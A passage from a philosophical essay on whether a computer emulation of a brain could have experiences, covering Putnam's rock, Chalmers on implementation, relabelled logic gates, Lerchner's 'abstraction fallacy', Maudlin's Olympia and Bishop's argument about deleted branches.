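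By this standard, some of the traditional evidence is weaker than it looks. Block and Fodor appealed in 1972 to the brain's plasticity, or its ability to use different parts for the same job. Children who lose the left half of the brain early in life, for example, often learn to speak with the right. But the right half may be using the same mechanism that the left would have used. In a series of experiments, Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the ferrets learned to use it to see. The rerouted tissue developed an organisation similar to that of ordinary visual cortex, and where it was less orderly, the ferrets also saw less well. The mechanism and the function therefore seem to have varied together.

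We can infer little about silicon from the lack of clear natural examples, however, because animals have inherited similar kinds of cells and evolution has had no other material to build brains from. By Polger and Shapiro's standard, a silicon brain that matched a human one in every causal respect that mattered would perform the same function in the same way, so even someone who rejected multiple realisation altogether could still agree that it saw red. Seth grants that such a brain is logically possible but doubts that the laws of nature allow it.

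### The argument from computable physics, and the simulated storm

If no coarse description of the brain will do, a computational functionalist can retreat to EuanMcLean's theoretical claim and include all the physics. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Everything in the person's brain happens according to physical laws.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can calculate what those laws imply for any physical system, as accurately as we like.
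3. So a computer could calculate everything that the person's brain does.
4. Therefore, that computer would have the person's experiences.

The second step is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and it is not certain. Seth accepts a modest version, on which a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute, but he is not convinced that everything a physical system does is computable. Physical quantities may vary continuously, in which case a digital computer can only approximate them, and in a chaotic system even a tiny error grows until the prediction is useless. On Mindscape, Block gave the example of radioactive decay, which produces a random series of numbers that no Turing machine can reproduce.

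These problems are less serious than they sound. A simulation with small errors, or with a different run of random events, still calculates something the person's brain could have done, and Byrnes's thermostat example suggests that this is close enough. The move from the third step to the fourth is a bigger problem. As Searle remarked, a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, because a computer that simulates a storm need not have the storm's properties.

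Sean Carroll, who hosts *Mindscape*, suggested that a person inside the simulated storm would say they were getting wet. Seth considers a similar objection and answers that it assumes what is in dispute, since the simulated person feels wet only if computation is enough for feeling. Seth is right, but the storm doesn't show that computation is not enough either, because some properties of a process carry over to its simulation even though others don't.

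| Property | What it takes to have it | Does a computer that simulates it have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Being wet | Water | No |
| Freezing | A liquid that turns into a crystalline solid | No |
| A star's gravity | A star's mass | No |
| Adding | Arriving at the right sum | Yes |
| Playing chess | Choosing moves according to the position and the rules | Yes |
| Reasoning | Drawing conclusions from premises | Probably, according to Block |
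| Seeing red | Disputed | Disputed |

The reply works for properties that require a particular material or physical effect, but not for those that consist in producing certain outputs from certain inputs, or in going through certain steps on the way. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. Block says we don't know whether experience is like gravity or like reasoning in this respect.

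In one respect, the emulation has a better claim to experience than the simulated storm has to wetness. We know the storm isn't wet because it does none of the things that wetness does, such as soaking the carpet in the computer room. With a camera and a robot body, the emulation does nearly everything that seeing red does in the person, such as picking out the ripe apple and comparing its colour to a fire engine's. Anyone who thinks the emulation lacks the experience has to say that its absence makes no difference to any of this. That isn't absurd, because the emulation also lacks the brain's chemistry without behaving any differently, but we can't observe the absence of experience as we can observe a dry carpet.

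The comparison also shows that extra physical detail can do little to support the theoretical claim. A simulation of every molecule in the storm is no wetter than a weather forecast. If experience is like wetness, simulating the person's atoms brings the computer no closer to seeing red than simulating her neurons did. If experience is like reasoning, the computer needs only the detail that the relevant steps involve, which may be much less than all the atoms. Simulating the atoms helps only if experience is a matter of computation and the computation depends on events at the atomic scale, and nobody has found evidence that it does.

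## Deciding whether a physical system carries out the description

The emulation has counted as matching the person because one formal description, F, fits both. This claim depends on what it takes for a description to fit a physical system. If F fits the computer only because an engineer chooses to read its voltages in a certain way, there is no fact about whether F(x) = F(y), and nobody's mind could depend on it. If the conditions for fitting are too easy to meet, F will also fit a rock.

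The least demanding condition is that the physical states keep in step with the formal ones. On this simple mapping account, a system implements an automaton over some period if there is a mapping f from its physical states to the automaton's states such that:

whenever the system passes from p to q during the period, the automaton's table takes f(p) to f(q)

For the drinks machine with a hinged arm, f maps the raised arm to S1 and the lowered arm to S2. The account does not limit which physical states f may group together, and critics of computational functionalism have used that freedom to argue that almost any physical system implements almost every computation.

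### Searle's wall and Putnam's rock

In 1990 Searle argued that any physical object can be seen as running any program. He thought that even the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, under a suitable interpretation. He concluded that what an object computes depends on an observer and is not one of the object's intrinsic physical properties.

Putnam had published a much more detailed argument two years earlier, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. By then he had turned against the view he proposed in 1967. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and answers it. Putnam starts from the principle that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. He then takes an arbitrary object, say a rock, over the seven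 minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. Let s₁ stand for the whole range of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for the range in the second, and so on. None of these ranges overlap, so Putnam can group them as he likes:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
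|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

If f takes a to A and b to B, the rock has implemented the automaton for seven minutes. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. One lists the states the automaton would go through, matches them in order to the rock's states, and groups together the rock's states that match the same automaton state. If implementing some automaton of this kind is enough for having a mind, the rock has that mind.

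Most people first object that the groups are artificial, since s₁ and s₃ may have nothing in common except that Putnam has grouped them together. Chalmers does not rely on this objection. Whether something has a mind is an objective matter, so the objection requires an objective distinction between natural and unnatural groups of states, and he doubts that any such distinction would work.

### What the rock would have done

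His own objection is that the rock goes through the right states only once, and by luck. A system implements a table only if any state that f maps to A would lead to one that f maps to B, however the system got there. The rock does not meet this condition even for the transitions that occurred. If a passing lorry had shaken it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state outside both groups. Putnam argued that a being who knew everything could work out the rock's next state from its present one, but he let that being also know what would strike the rock during the next minute. This allows too much, because the rock's present state is supposed to produce the next one under the laws of nature.

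The rest of the table is a bigger problem. Suppose the automaton also has states C, D and E, with the rules C → D, D → E and E → C. It never enters them on this run, but a system that implements it must be such that it would have gone to D if it had been in C. Putnam's mapping doesn't even specify which states of the rock would count as C. It reproduces one run of the automaton, and many different tables could have produced that run. A videotape of someone's life also goes through a sequence of states, but it could not have done anything else. (Tim Maudlin has questioned whether possibilities that never come up could matter to what someone is experiencing now.)

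Putnam objected to a related demand for counterfactuals because they depend on a vague idea of which possible situations are most similar to the actual one. Chalmers replies that his own requirement does not involve similarity. It covers all, or perhaps nearly all, situations in which the system is in the state, just as the law of gravity covers any two masses and not only those that attract each other between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

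So far this looks like a decisive answer, but Chalmers goes on to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a long series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, a part that has many possible states and stays in whichever one it is put. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and a mark scratched on the rock as the dial. The states of the automaton can then be assigned to combinations of clock and dial:

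| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 | Clock at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | C | D | E |

The dial is at 1, so the object alternates between A and B. But if the dial had been at 2 and the clock at 1, the object would have been in C and then moved to D. As long as the clock keeps entering new states, all five rules hold, including those for states that never occur. Nearly every object therefore implements every automaton without inputs, even under the stricter definition.

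Chalmers concludes that finite automata without inputs are the wrong kind of description for a mind. Such an automaton can follow only one path from each state, and every path ends in a loop. But a person's life could have gone in many different ways, depending on what happened to her.

### Why inputs are not enough

When an automaton has inputs, its next state can depend on the input as well as its current state. In the drinks machine, for example, a nickel and a dime lead from S1 to different states. Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement such an automaton, since it does not take the inputs or give the outputs. But he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs does implement it, whatever happens in between, which would make functionalism no improvement on behaviourism.

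Chalmers finds that a system with a dial and a record of its inputs satisfies an automaton's rules for inputs that never arrive as well as for those that do. Suppose that some part of the system enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. For each series, we can work out which state the automaton would have reached and group the system's states to match. A clock and a dial are not enough, because the clock would go through the same series of states whatever the inputs were.

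The result is hard to accept. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second machine's automaton, even though it never does any arithmetic. By the same reasoning, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances implement the same automata if each carries a video camera and has a dial in a pocket.

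Block's lookup-table machine already contains such a record, because it has a separate sheet for every possible history. With a dial added, it implements the same automaton as the person it imitates, at least until the table runs out. Most functionalists deny that this machine thinks, but they can't justify this with a description that treats each total state as a single unit.

Chalmers adds another argument to the same effect. Any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler one that also has this behaviour. If the mind depends only on the simpler automaton, because that automaton is enough to produce the behaviour, then any two systems that behave alike have the same mind. A functionalist who wants to avoid this conclusion must either reject the tempting premise that the extra structure is irrelevant or stop describing minds by undivided states.

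### Automata with parts

Chalmers uses combinatorial-state automata. The total state of such an automaton is a list of the states of its parts, [S¹, S², … Sⁿ], and its rules specify how each part's next state depends on the whole list and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a different region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rules require.

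Ten parts that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 total states. If there are no inputs, the table has one rule for each total state, so a system has to satisfy 1,024 conditionals of the form "if the parts were in this total state, they would go into that one". A run of seven steps includes at most seven total states and six transitions, so at least 1,018 of the conditionals are about transitions that did not occur in that run.

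The rock is excluded because the parts have to vary independently, not because there are many conditionals. An automaton with 1,024 undivided states and no inputs also has 1,024 rules, and a clock with a dial satisfies them all. Two parts are enough to show why independence matters. Suppose that at each step the left part takes on the right part's old state, and the right part takes on the left's. If they start as (1, 0), they alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Now suppose each half of a rock contains a clock. We can call the left half's state 1 in odd minutes and 0 in even minutes, and label the right half the opposite way. The rock's actual run then matches the description.

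But suppose the right half had been in one of its 1 states during the first minute. The rules require the left half to take on the right half's previous state, so it should be in 1 during the second minute. It would have gone to 0 instead, because its clock runs independently of the right half. Grouping the states differently can't fix this, because the rules require the left half's next state to depend on the right half, and it doesn't under any grouping.

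The old mapping trick works only if every part keeps a record of every other part. Chalmers considers a system of three parts in which each part, at each step, records the previous contents of all three and the latest input. No information is lost, so a suitable mapping exists. But the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. With 86 billion parts, one for each neuron, each record would become 86 billion times longer at every step, and within eight steps it would contain more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

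No such system could exist, but it is conceivable, and Chalmers thinks it should not count as an implementation either. He suggests that a genuine implementation might need one uniform mechanism behind each transition instead of a huge number of unrelated ones, but he doesn't know how to state this precisely. The lack of a precise condition matters only for the strong sense of "fix", which also covers systems that the laws of nature rule out.

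In another respect, the condition may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data to wherever there is free space, so the record for one neuron may be in different places at different times. The emulation could easily work this way, and then its parts would not have fixed regions. But we can't drop the requirement of separate regions, because then any system that implemented the undivided version of the automaton would also implement the divided one. Chalmers proposes a two-stage check. We first establish that the computer implements a more complicated automaton, whose parts are memory locations and pointers to them, and then show mathematically how the simpler automaton is contained in it. This seems a reasonable way to handle the emulation, although it leaves open what counts as being "contained in" another automaton.

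### Relabelling an AND gate

Counterfactuals and separate parts exclude the rock, but they don't leave every system with exactly one description. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, give an example that they credit to Spencer and colleagues (2013). An electronic gate takes two voltages and produces a third:

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
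|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

A gate that outputs 5 V when both inputs are 5 V, and 0 V otherwise, computes AND if 5 V means "true" and OR if 0 V means "true". Both descriptions are correct for all four input combinations, including those that never occur, so Chalmers's conditionals don't determine which one is right. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a system computes always depends partly on an observer's mapping.

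The conclusion is correct about "true" and "false", but these words should not be in a formal description. Swapping the names S1 and S2 throughout the drinks machine's table would not change what the machine must do to fit the table. Similarly, the columns for AND and OR describe one pattern under different names. Swapping the labels of all the voltages in the emulation would turn every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, but each record would still depend on the others as before. A functionalist can accept that F does not determine whether 5 V means "true", because that is a question about content, which also depends on the system's surroundings.

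A harder case is a gate that responds to three ranges of voltage: low (under 2.5 V), middle (2.5 to 5 V) and high (over 5 V). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we count low and middle as 0 and high as 1, the device is an AND gate. If we count only low as 0, it is an OR gate. The two descriptions group the physical states differently, so renaming the values can't turn one into the other. For example, inputs of 3 V and 7 V count as 0 and 1 under the first grouping, but both count as 1 under the second. The device satisfies both descriptions, and would do so whatever its inputs were. Shagrir has used a device of this kind to argue that physical structure doesn't settle which computation a system performs.

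### One system, several descriptions

Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton. Everything implements the trivial automaton that has only one state, and a computer can run several programs at once. In his view, this doesn't make implementation subjective. An observer can choose which description to discuss, but not whether it is true. However, it does affect what a description can fix. The claim that F(x) = F(y) implies M(x) = M(y) treats F as though each system had just one formal description and one mental state. With D for a description of the right kind and s for a state in it, the claim should be:

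if x carries out D and is in state s of D, then x has the mental state m(D, s)

A system that carries out two such descriptions may then have two minds. Chalmers expects this of a sufficiently powerful computer running two intelligent programs at once, and he suggests ascribing mental states to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. In the Chinese room, he argues, the man's brain implements one automaton and the symbols on paper implement another, since what happens to each symbol depends on the others and would have been different if they had been. He concludes that we should expect two minds, and that the man's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about whether the other mind understands it. This strengthens the systems reply by identifying what the second mind would consist in, but it assumes that carrying out the right automaton is enough for a mind, which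 Searle denies.

An extra description doesn't always add a mind. The person's brain has one description in terms of neurons and another in terms of larger regions, but if the second follows from the first, a functionalist can treat them as two accounts of one mind. The three-range gate is more worrying because its groupings cut across each other. If a whole brain could be regrouped like that, it might simultaneously carry out one description of someone looking at a red apple and another of someone looking at something else. Nobody has shown that a brain can be regrouped this way while all the conditionals still hold. Bishop and Nasuto themselves say that fewer consistent descriptions remain as a system gets more complex. But more than one could remain, and Chalmers's definition doesn't guarantee that only one of them describes a mind.

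Integrated information theory avoids this result by stipulating that only the set of units with the most integrated information counts. Kanai and Ma do not assume this and allow that a system might have experiences at more than one level of description at once.

### What the mechanism treats as the same

The problem with the simple mapping account is that it lets the observer choose which physical states to group together. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, the system's own organization determines the grouping. A computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule, and the rule depends on differences between those states, not on what they are made of. Its parts count as computational because of what they contribute to the mechanism. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, explain how this applies to digits. The names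 "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the grouping of voltages into digits is not, because it depends on which voltages the rest of the mechanism responds to in the same way.

This excludes the rock without distinguishing natural from unnatural states, since nothing in the rock responds in the same way to its states at 12:00 and 12:02. It can also decide what the three-range gate does in a particular circuit. If the gate's output goes to a component that switches on above 5 V, low and middle outputs have the same effect, and the gate works as an AND gate. If the component switches on above 2.5 V, it works as an OR gate. But an engineer could connect the output to one component of each kind. Both groupings would then affect what happens next, and the mechanistic account gives no reason to prefer either. Perhaps we should accept that the gate performs two computations.

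Bishop and Nasuto argue that even this account needs an observer. They say that if two physically different systems perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. Marcin Miłkowski suggests that natural selection, rather than an engineer or interpreter, gives a mechanism its function. Bishop and Nasuto reply that a mechanism with one evolved function can still support several incompatible computational descriptions.

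The point about types proves too much, because it applies equally to pumps. "Pump" is also an abstract type that hearts and machines can share, and we need a definition to decide what counts as one, but hearts moved blood before anyone defined the word. The reply to Miłkowski is better, since evolution may favour what a mechanism does without favouring one way of dividing it into states. But it shows only that several descriptions may be correct, not that an observer makes any of them correct.

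### Lerchner's mapmaker

The most ambitious recent version of the objection comes from Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a description which only a conscious being can supply, so consciousness can't be the product of computation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A physical system computes only relative to a mapping from its physical states to abstract states.
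2. Physical quantities vary continuously. To get symbols, someone has to treat a large number of slightly different physical states as one item in a finite alphabet.
3. The abstract states are concepts, and an agent can form a concept such as "red" only by abstracting from its own experiences of red.
4. So nothing is a computation unless there is already an agent with experiences.
5. Therefore, computation cannot be what produces experience.

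Lerchner calls the agent a mapmaker and calls the work in the second step alphabetisation. He distinguishes this from discretisation, in which a circuit settles on its own into a stable condition such as 5 V. A rise from 2.0 V to 2.1 V physically changes the circuit without changing the computation, because the mapmaker treats the two voltages as the same symbol.

Lerchner answers two objections in advance. The first is that programs that sort data into clusters may seem to form concepts without having any experiences. He replies that a cluster is only a dense region in a mathematical space, and that a group of red things becomes the concept "red" only for a subject whose experience of red unites them. The second is that the mapmaker sounds like a little man in the head who reads the brain's symbols. He replies that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters its surroundings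 into separate states, so nobody has to read them.

Lerchner also argues that what a symbol means never affects what a computer does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, whether the symbol stands for pain or for nothing. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, so his is a substrate view that doesn't limit consciousness to living things.

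The third step is the weakest. Lerchner takes the abstract states to be concepts like "red" or "pain", which a user has in mind when interpreting the machine. But in a functionalist's description, an abstract state is only a position in a pattern of causes and effects, and that pattern would hold even if nobody had ever labelled anything "pain".

The second step has a similar problem. In a working chip, 2.0 V and 2.1 V count as the same because the next transistor responds to both in the same way, whether or not anyone interprets the voltages. In Lerchner's own terms, that is discretisation, and it is all the grouping that a computational functionalist needs. His answer about the little man makes this point harder for him to reject. If an organism's metabolism can sort its surroundings into separate states without an interpreter, he needs to explain why a transistor can't do the same with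 voltages. Lerchner would presumably answer that only the organism has experiences, which may be true but is the conclusion he set out to prove.

Lerchner's point about logic gates applies to neurons as well. A neuron fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, and a physiologist can explain this without mentioning pain. Lerchner can say that the person's pain consists in physical events in her brain and therefore has the same effects they do. But a functionalist can say the same about a state of the emulation, which consists in physical events in the computer.

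### Functionalism without an interpreter

Ma and Kanai agree with Lerchner that consciousness can't depend on labels that somebody gives to a machine's states. They repeat one of his examples, a changing voltage that could be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a series of stock prices, and nothing in the voltage favours either reading. But they deny that all computational properties depend on such labels. On their view, which they call intrinsic computational functionalism, if consciousness is computational, it depends on an organisation that the system has whether or not anyone describes it.

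They propose two conditions for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. First, it must stay the same when we rename the system's variables, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the x and y axes. Second, it must belong to an organised set of variables that affect one another, as shown by what happens when someone interferes with them. A strip made of two metals bends in the heat whatever we call its states, so it meets the first condition. But it fails the second because its only relevant variable is its temperature, which leaves no parts to affect one another. A recording of a complicated process has many parts, but it also fails the second condition because changing one frame doesn't affect the next.

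A Hopfield network, a set of connected units that settle into one of several stored patterns, satisfies both conditions. If someone flips a unit, the others may correct the error, or the whole network may move to a different pattern. Renaming the units changes none of this. A lookup table with the same outputs responds quite differently when someone interferes with its internal states. Ma and Kanai don't suggest that a Hopfield network is conscious. Their conditions are necessary for a property to be relevant, but they say that even together these aren't sufficient for consciousness.

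Ma and Kanai reply to Lerchner that describing a system involves different kinds of choice. The names an investigator gives to the system's states imply nothing about what it will do, so they can't be wrong about it. The investigator also has to choose where the system ends, which variables to measure, and how to disturb them. These choices can turn out to be mistaken, because they lead to predictions about what will happen when someone interferes with the system. Once they are made, Ma and Kanai hold, the system's own responses determine how finely to divide its states. Several measures could be used to select the division, including effective information, which favours the level at which setting the present state gives an investigator the most information about the next one.

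A defender of Lerchner could answer that deciding which disturbances to consider already means choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai rightly reply that a choice an experiment can count against is not arbitrary in the way a name is. However, two sets of variables might both pass every test, as both groupings of the three-range gate do, and testability then gives no reason to choose between them.

They concede that their account contains no principle by which a system selects its own boundary and variables, so the level of description is independent of observers only once someone has chosen these well. Different measures can give different levels, and the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They also leave open which kinds of organisation matter for experience and whether a digital computer can have them. They accept that if experience depends on molecules, a digital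 computer lacks it for the same reason that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar.

Kanai and Ma supply the mathematics. Canonical functionalism is their name for the earlier proposal to merge internal states with the same possible future outputs. Once the inputs and outputs are fixed, it leaves an observer no grouping to do. In the later version, which adds internal interventions, two states x and y count as the same only if:

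Tr(x, a, w, J) = Tr(y, a, w, J), for every a, w and J

Here a is a way of interfering with the system, w is a series of further inputs, J is a set of parts to observe, and Tr is the sequence of states an observer of those parts would see.

They also set conditions on how an investigator may group physical states. Physical processes in the system must carry out the transitions between groups, and the present group, together with the inputs and interventions, must determine the next one. This second condition is close to EuanMcLean's requirement that nothing a description leaves out should affect what happens in it. A rock fails these tests because any correspondence between its states and those of a mind breaks down as soon as someone disturbs the rock.

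Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on a certain structure, systems with the same structure have the same experiences, but they point out that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The difficult questions are whether experience does depend only on such a structure and whether a particular machine has that structure. Kanai and Ma's formal work covers only deterministic systems with finitely many states that change in discrete steps, whereas brains are noisy and probably continuous. To allow for this, they add a version of the theorem for systems with similar structures, which assumes that a small difference in structure can make only a small difference to experience. Nothing in the mathematics supports that assumption, and it may fail for some kinds of experience.

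### Testing the emulation

None of this gives much reason to doubt that the emulation carries out the person's neuron-level description. The technicians can set the record for one neuron to "firing" and see whether the other records change as the person's neurons would. They could never test every total state, because 86 billion neurons, each either firing or silent, have 2 to the power of 86 billion total states. But Chalmers notes that when a part depends on only a few others, the conditionals need mention only those. If each of the ten on/off parts depends on just two others, four conditionals per part are enough, which makes 40 in total instead of 1,024. The reduction is smaller for neurons, since each may depend on thousands of others, but the technicians can also examine the program and the circuits that update the records.

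They could also record the computer's entire memory while the emulation looks at the apple, then play the recording back on another machine, with a separate region for each record. The second machine would go through the same states in the same order. But changing a neuron's record halfway through would not change the next frame, so the second machine does not carry out the description.

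## Whether parts that stay idle can matter

The playback machine steps through the emulation's recorded states. It fails to carry out the description only because of what it would have done if someone had changed a record, which no one does during the playback. If the emulation has the experience of seeing a red apple and the playback doesn't, experience may depend partly on events that never happen.

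The two machines also differ in that the emulation calculates each new state from the last, while the playback only copies it. But suppose technicians connect the playback to spare machinery that would take over if anything departed from the recording. The combined device would respond to any change as the emulation would, yet the spare machinery does nothing as long as the recording is followed. Many people think an experience depends only on what is happening at the time. If they are right, idle machinery can't make the difference between seeing red and seeing nothing.

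### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this worry into an argument against computational theories of experience. He asks how little a machine could do while running a program that supposedly produces an experience such as a toothache. He doesn't rely on the feeling that beer cans or water pipes can't be conscious, since he finds it just as mysterious that neurons can be.

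He uses a Turing machine, which reads and changes the entries on a tape one at a time and passes through internal states according to a table. The construction has four steps:

1. **The original machine.** Klara is any machine that runs the program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where full means 1 and empty means 0. Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right. If the program returns to an earlier trough, he puts a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same entry.
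2. **The replay.** An arm with a hose replaces Klara. It moves along the row, filling some troughs and knocking open the drains of others, exactly as Klara would have done. It would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't performing any interesting computation.
3. **The spare machinery.** Each trough gets a float, which the arm unlatches as it passes. The float moves only if the water isn't at the expected level. A chain connects it to a complete copy of Klara, which a block of wood holds still in the state that Klara would have reached at that step. If the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, the copy starts and the arm stops.
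4. **The blockage.** Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. It touches nothing, but the copy would jam if the chain ever pulled out the block.

Maudlin calls the machine in the third step Olympia. It satisfies the program's whole table, because a copy of Klara would take over as soon as the arm was about to go wrong. But when it runs on the original tape, the floats and the copies don't move. The metal in the fourth step removes Olympia's ability to respond to other tapes, but it doesn't affect the arm.

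In another version, the chains slowly rust as Olympia repeats the same run. At some point they become too weak to pull out a block. If running the program produces a toothache, the toothache must disappear from that run onwards, although nothing else about the run has changed.

Bruno Marchal independently found a related argument, the movie-graph argument, in 1988, according to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a mailing-list post about Maudlin's paper.

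### The same construction with a lamp

The push-button lamp from the unfolding argument is small enough to check by hand. Its unit A responds to the button and to unit B, and B then copies A. We can use the same run as before, in which someone presses the button at the first and third steps.

To replay this run, we can disconnect the units from the button and from each other, and fit a rotating drum like the one in a music box. The drum's pins set both units to 1, then 1, then 0. For the backup, we add a lever that moves only if the button or B differs from the recorded run at the start of a step. If the lever moves, it pulls a wire that stops the drum and starts a spare loop from the current settings.

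| Device | Lamp if the presses are 1, 0, 1 (the actual run) | Lamp if the presses had been 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original loop | On, on, off | On, off, on |
| Drum alone | On, on, off | On, on, off |
| Drum with backup connected | On, on, off | On, off, on |
| Drum with the wire cut | On, on, off | On, on, off |

In the actual run, the last two devices do exactly the same things, and they differ only in a wire that nothing pulls. The lever stays still in both because its check of the button and B turns up nothing unexpected.

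### Three premises that can't all be true

Nobody thinks the lamp has experiences, but Olympia is supposed to be running a program that produces a toothache. Maudlin's argument uses three premises:

- **Sufficiency:** any machine that runs the right program on the right tape has the toothache.
- **Necessity:** nothing has the toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience on activity:** if two systems go through the same physical activity during a period, they have the same experiences during it.

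Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache when the spare copies are in working order, and necessity implies that it has none when the metal is in the gears. But Olympia's activity is the same in both cases, so supervenience on activity implies that it has a toothache in both or in neither.

A physicalist can give up supervenience on activity. The metal is a physical difference, so experience could still depend on Olympia's complete physical state. But then a piece of metal could end a toothache without touching anything. Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose that researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. Between the two periods, the brain lost a connection that carried no signal in either. Anyone who denies that experience supervenes on activity has to allow that the person might have been conscious the first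 time but not the second.

The metal changes what Olympia would have done, but it does not seem to change Olympia's actual activity. Maudlin compares a pinball table on which the ball always follows the same path from a given start. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, it still follows that path for the same reasons. The table would have behaved differently after a different launch, but nothing different is happening on it now.

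Someone who defends only the claim that F(x) = F(y) implies M(x) = M(y) can give up necessity more easily than Maudlin suggests. That claim allows the same mental state under a different description, so the blocked Olympia could have a toothache. But if it does, the arm's movement is enough for a toothache whether or not it carries out the program, and the program no longer explains why there is one. The playback of the emulation would likewise presumably see red.

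Maudlin gives up the claim that running the right program is enough for consciousness. He concludes that the brain's active causal connections matter, as well as what it would have done in other circumstances. In Klara, the water in a trough helps to cause what the machine does next, whereas the arm moves on regardless. His conclusion allows for consciousness in silicon, or even in water pipes, as long as the parts affect one another in the right way, and it does not count against functionalism in general.

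Computationalists could also stop trying to explain experience and keep their account of intelligence and understanding, which seem to depend more on what a system would do. Maudlin objects that moving the metal a few centimetres would then determine whether Olympia solved a problem intelligently or stupidly. This is less absurd than the toothache case. A pupil who has memorised one answer may write the same digits as a pupil who can do long division, and we tell them apart by what they would have done with other numbers.

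### Deleting the branches that a robot never uses

Maudlin adds idle machinery to a replay, whereas *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) starts with a complete program and removes the unused parts. Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program reproduces in detail the organisation of a system known to have experiences. A red square stays in front of R1's camera throughout, and the robot keeps reporting the colour.

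Because the input is fixed, the program takes only one branch wherever it could have taken several. Bishop deletes the unused branches one at a time. For the lamp, there are eight possible series of three steps. Deleting the branch for "no press" at the first step removes four of them, deleting "press" at the second removes two more, and deleting "no press" at the third removes one, leaving only the series that actually occurs. The same process turns Bishop's robot into R2, which can only go through one fixed series of states.

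If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must change at some point during the deletions that turn R1 into R2. Yet each deletion removes only steps that the robot never takes. Bishop finds it incredible that this could affect what the robot sees, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. He then argues that any open physical system can generate R2's series of states under Putnam's mapping. If the robot sees red, so does a rock, and Bishop takes this to refute functionalism.

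*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* presents Bishop's case as a dilemma. If computation involves little or no causation, what a system computes depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. If computation involves causation in a stronger sense, the explanation has to mention states the system never enters.

Bishop modelled his argument on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips one by one, and the question is when her experience would fade. Both arguments connect two systems by a series of small changes, and an opponent has to say which change matters. Replacing neurons changes what the active parts are made of but not how they would respond to other signals. Bishop's argument relies on deleting branches, which removes those other responses while leaving the activity the same. Someone can therefore accept either argument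 and reject the other.

Chalmers, who devised the neuron argument, rejects Bishop's argument because the deletions turn the robot into a "wind-up" system and plausibly destroy its beliefs. The neuron argument relies on the person's beliefs staying the same throughout. Bishop had anticipated part of this reply. He imagines a fault that makes R1's image memory show a red square whatever is in front of the camera. R1 can then no longer respond to what the camera records, but its program is unchanged, so Bishop argues that its experience should be unchanged too. Chalmers answers that such a robot is like a blind person. It has lost its sensitivity to light, but its internal processes would still respond to one another differently in different circumstances. He thinks an ordinary person and a blind person are conscious, while a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one series of brain states probably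 isn't.

Chalmers is right that the fault in the image memory and the deletions are different kinds of change. But his humanoid example doesn't show which difference matters. Perhaps the humanoid lacks experience because, as in a playback, its brain states don't cause one another. Bishop's deletions needn't have that effect, since each remaining state can still cause the next.

Chalmers also says that it is hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness, so it is little more mysterious if some of the relevant properties are dispositions. This is a fair answer to someone who finds the idea incomprehensible, but it gives no reason to think that unused branches do affect experience.

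The last step of Bishop's argument, from the robot to the rock, is weaker. Even after the deletions, the robot can have separate parts that act on one another during the run, whereas the rock has only a series of total states that Putnam has labelled. A functionalist who requires a match between parts can therefore allow that the stripped robot sees red without saying the same of the rock.

### Sam's pain

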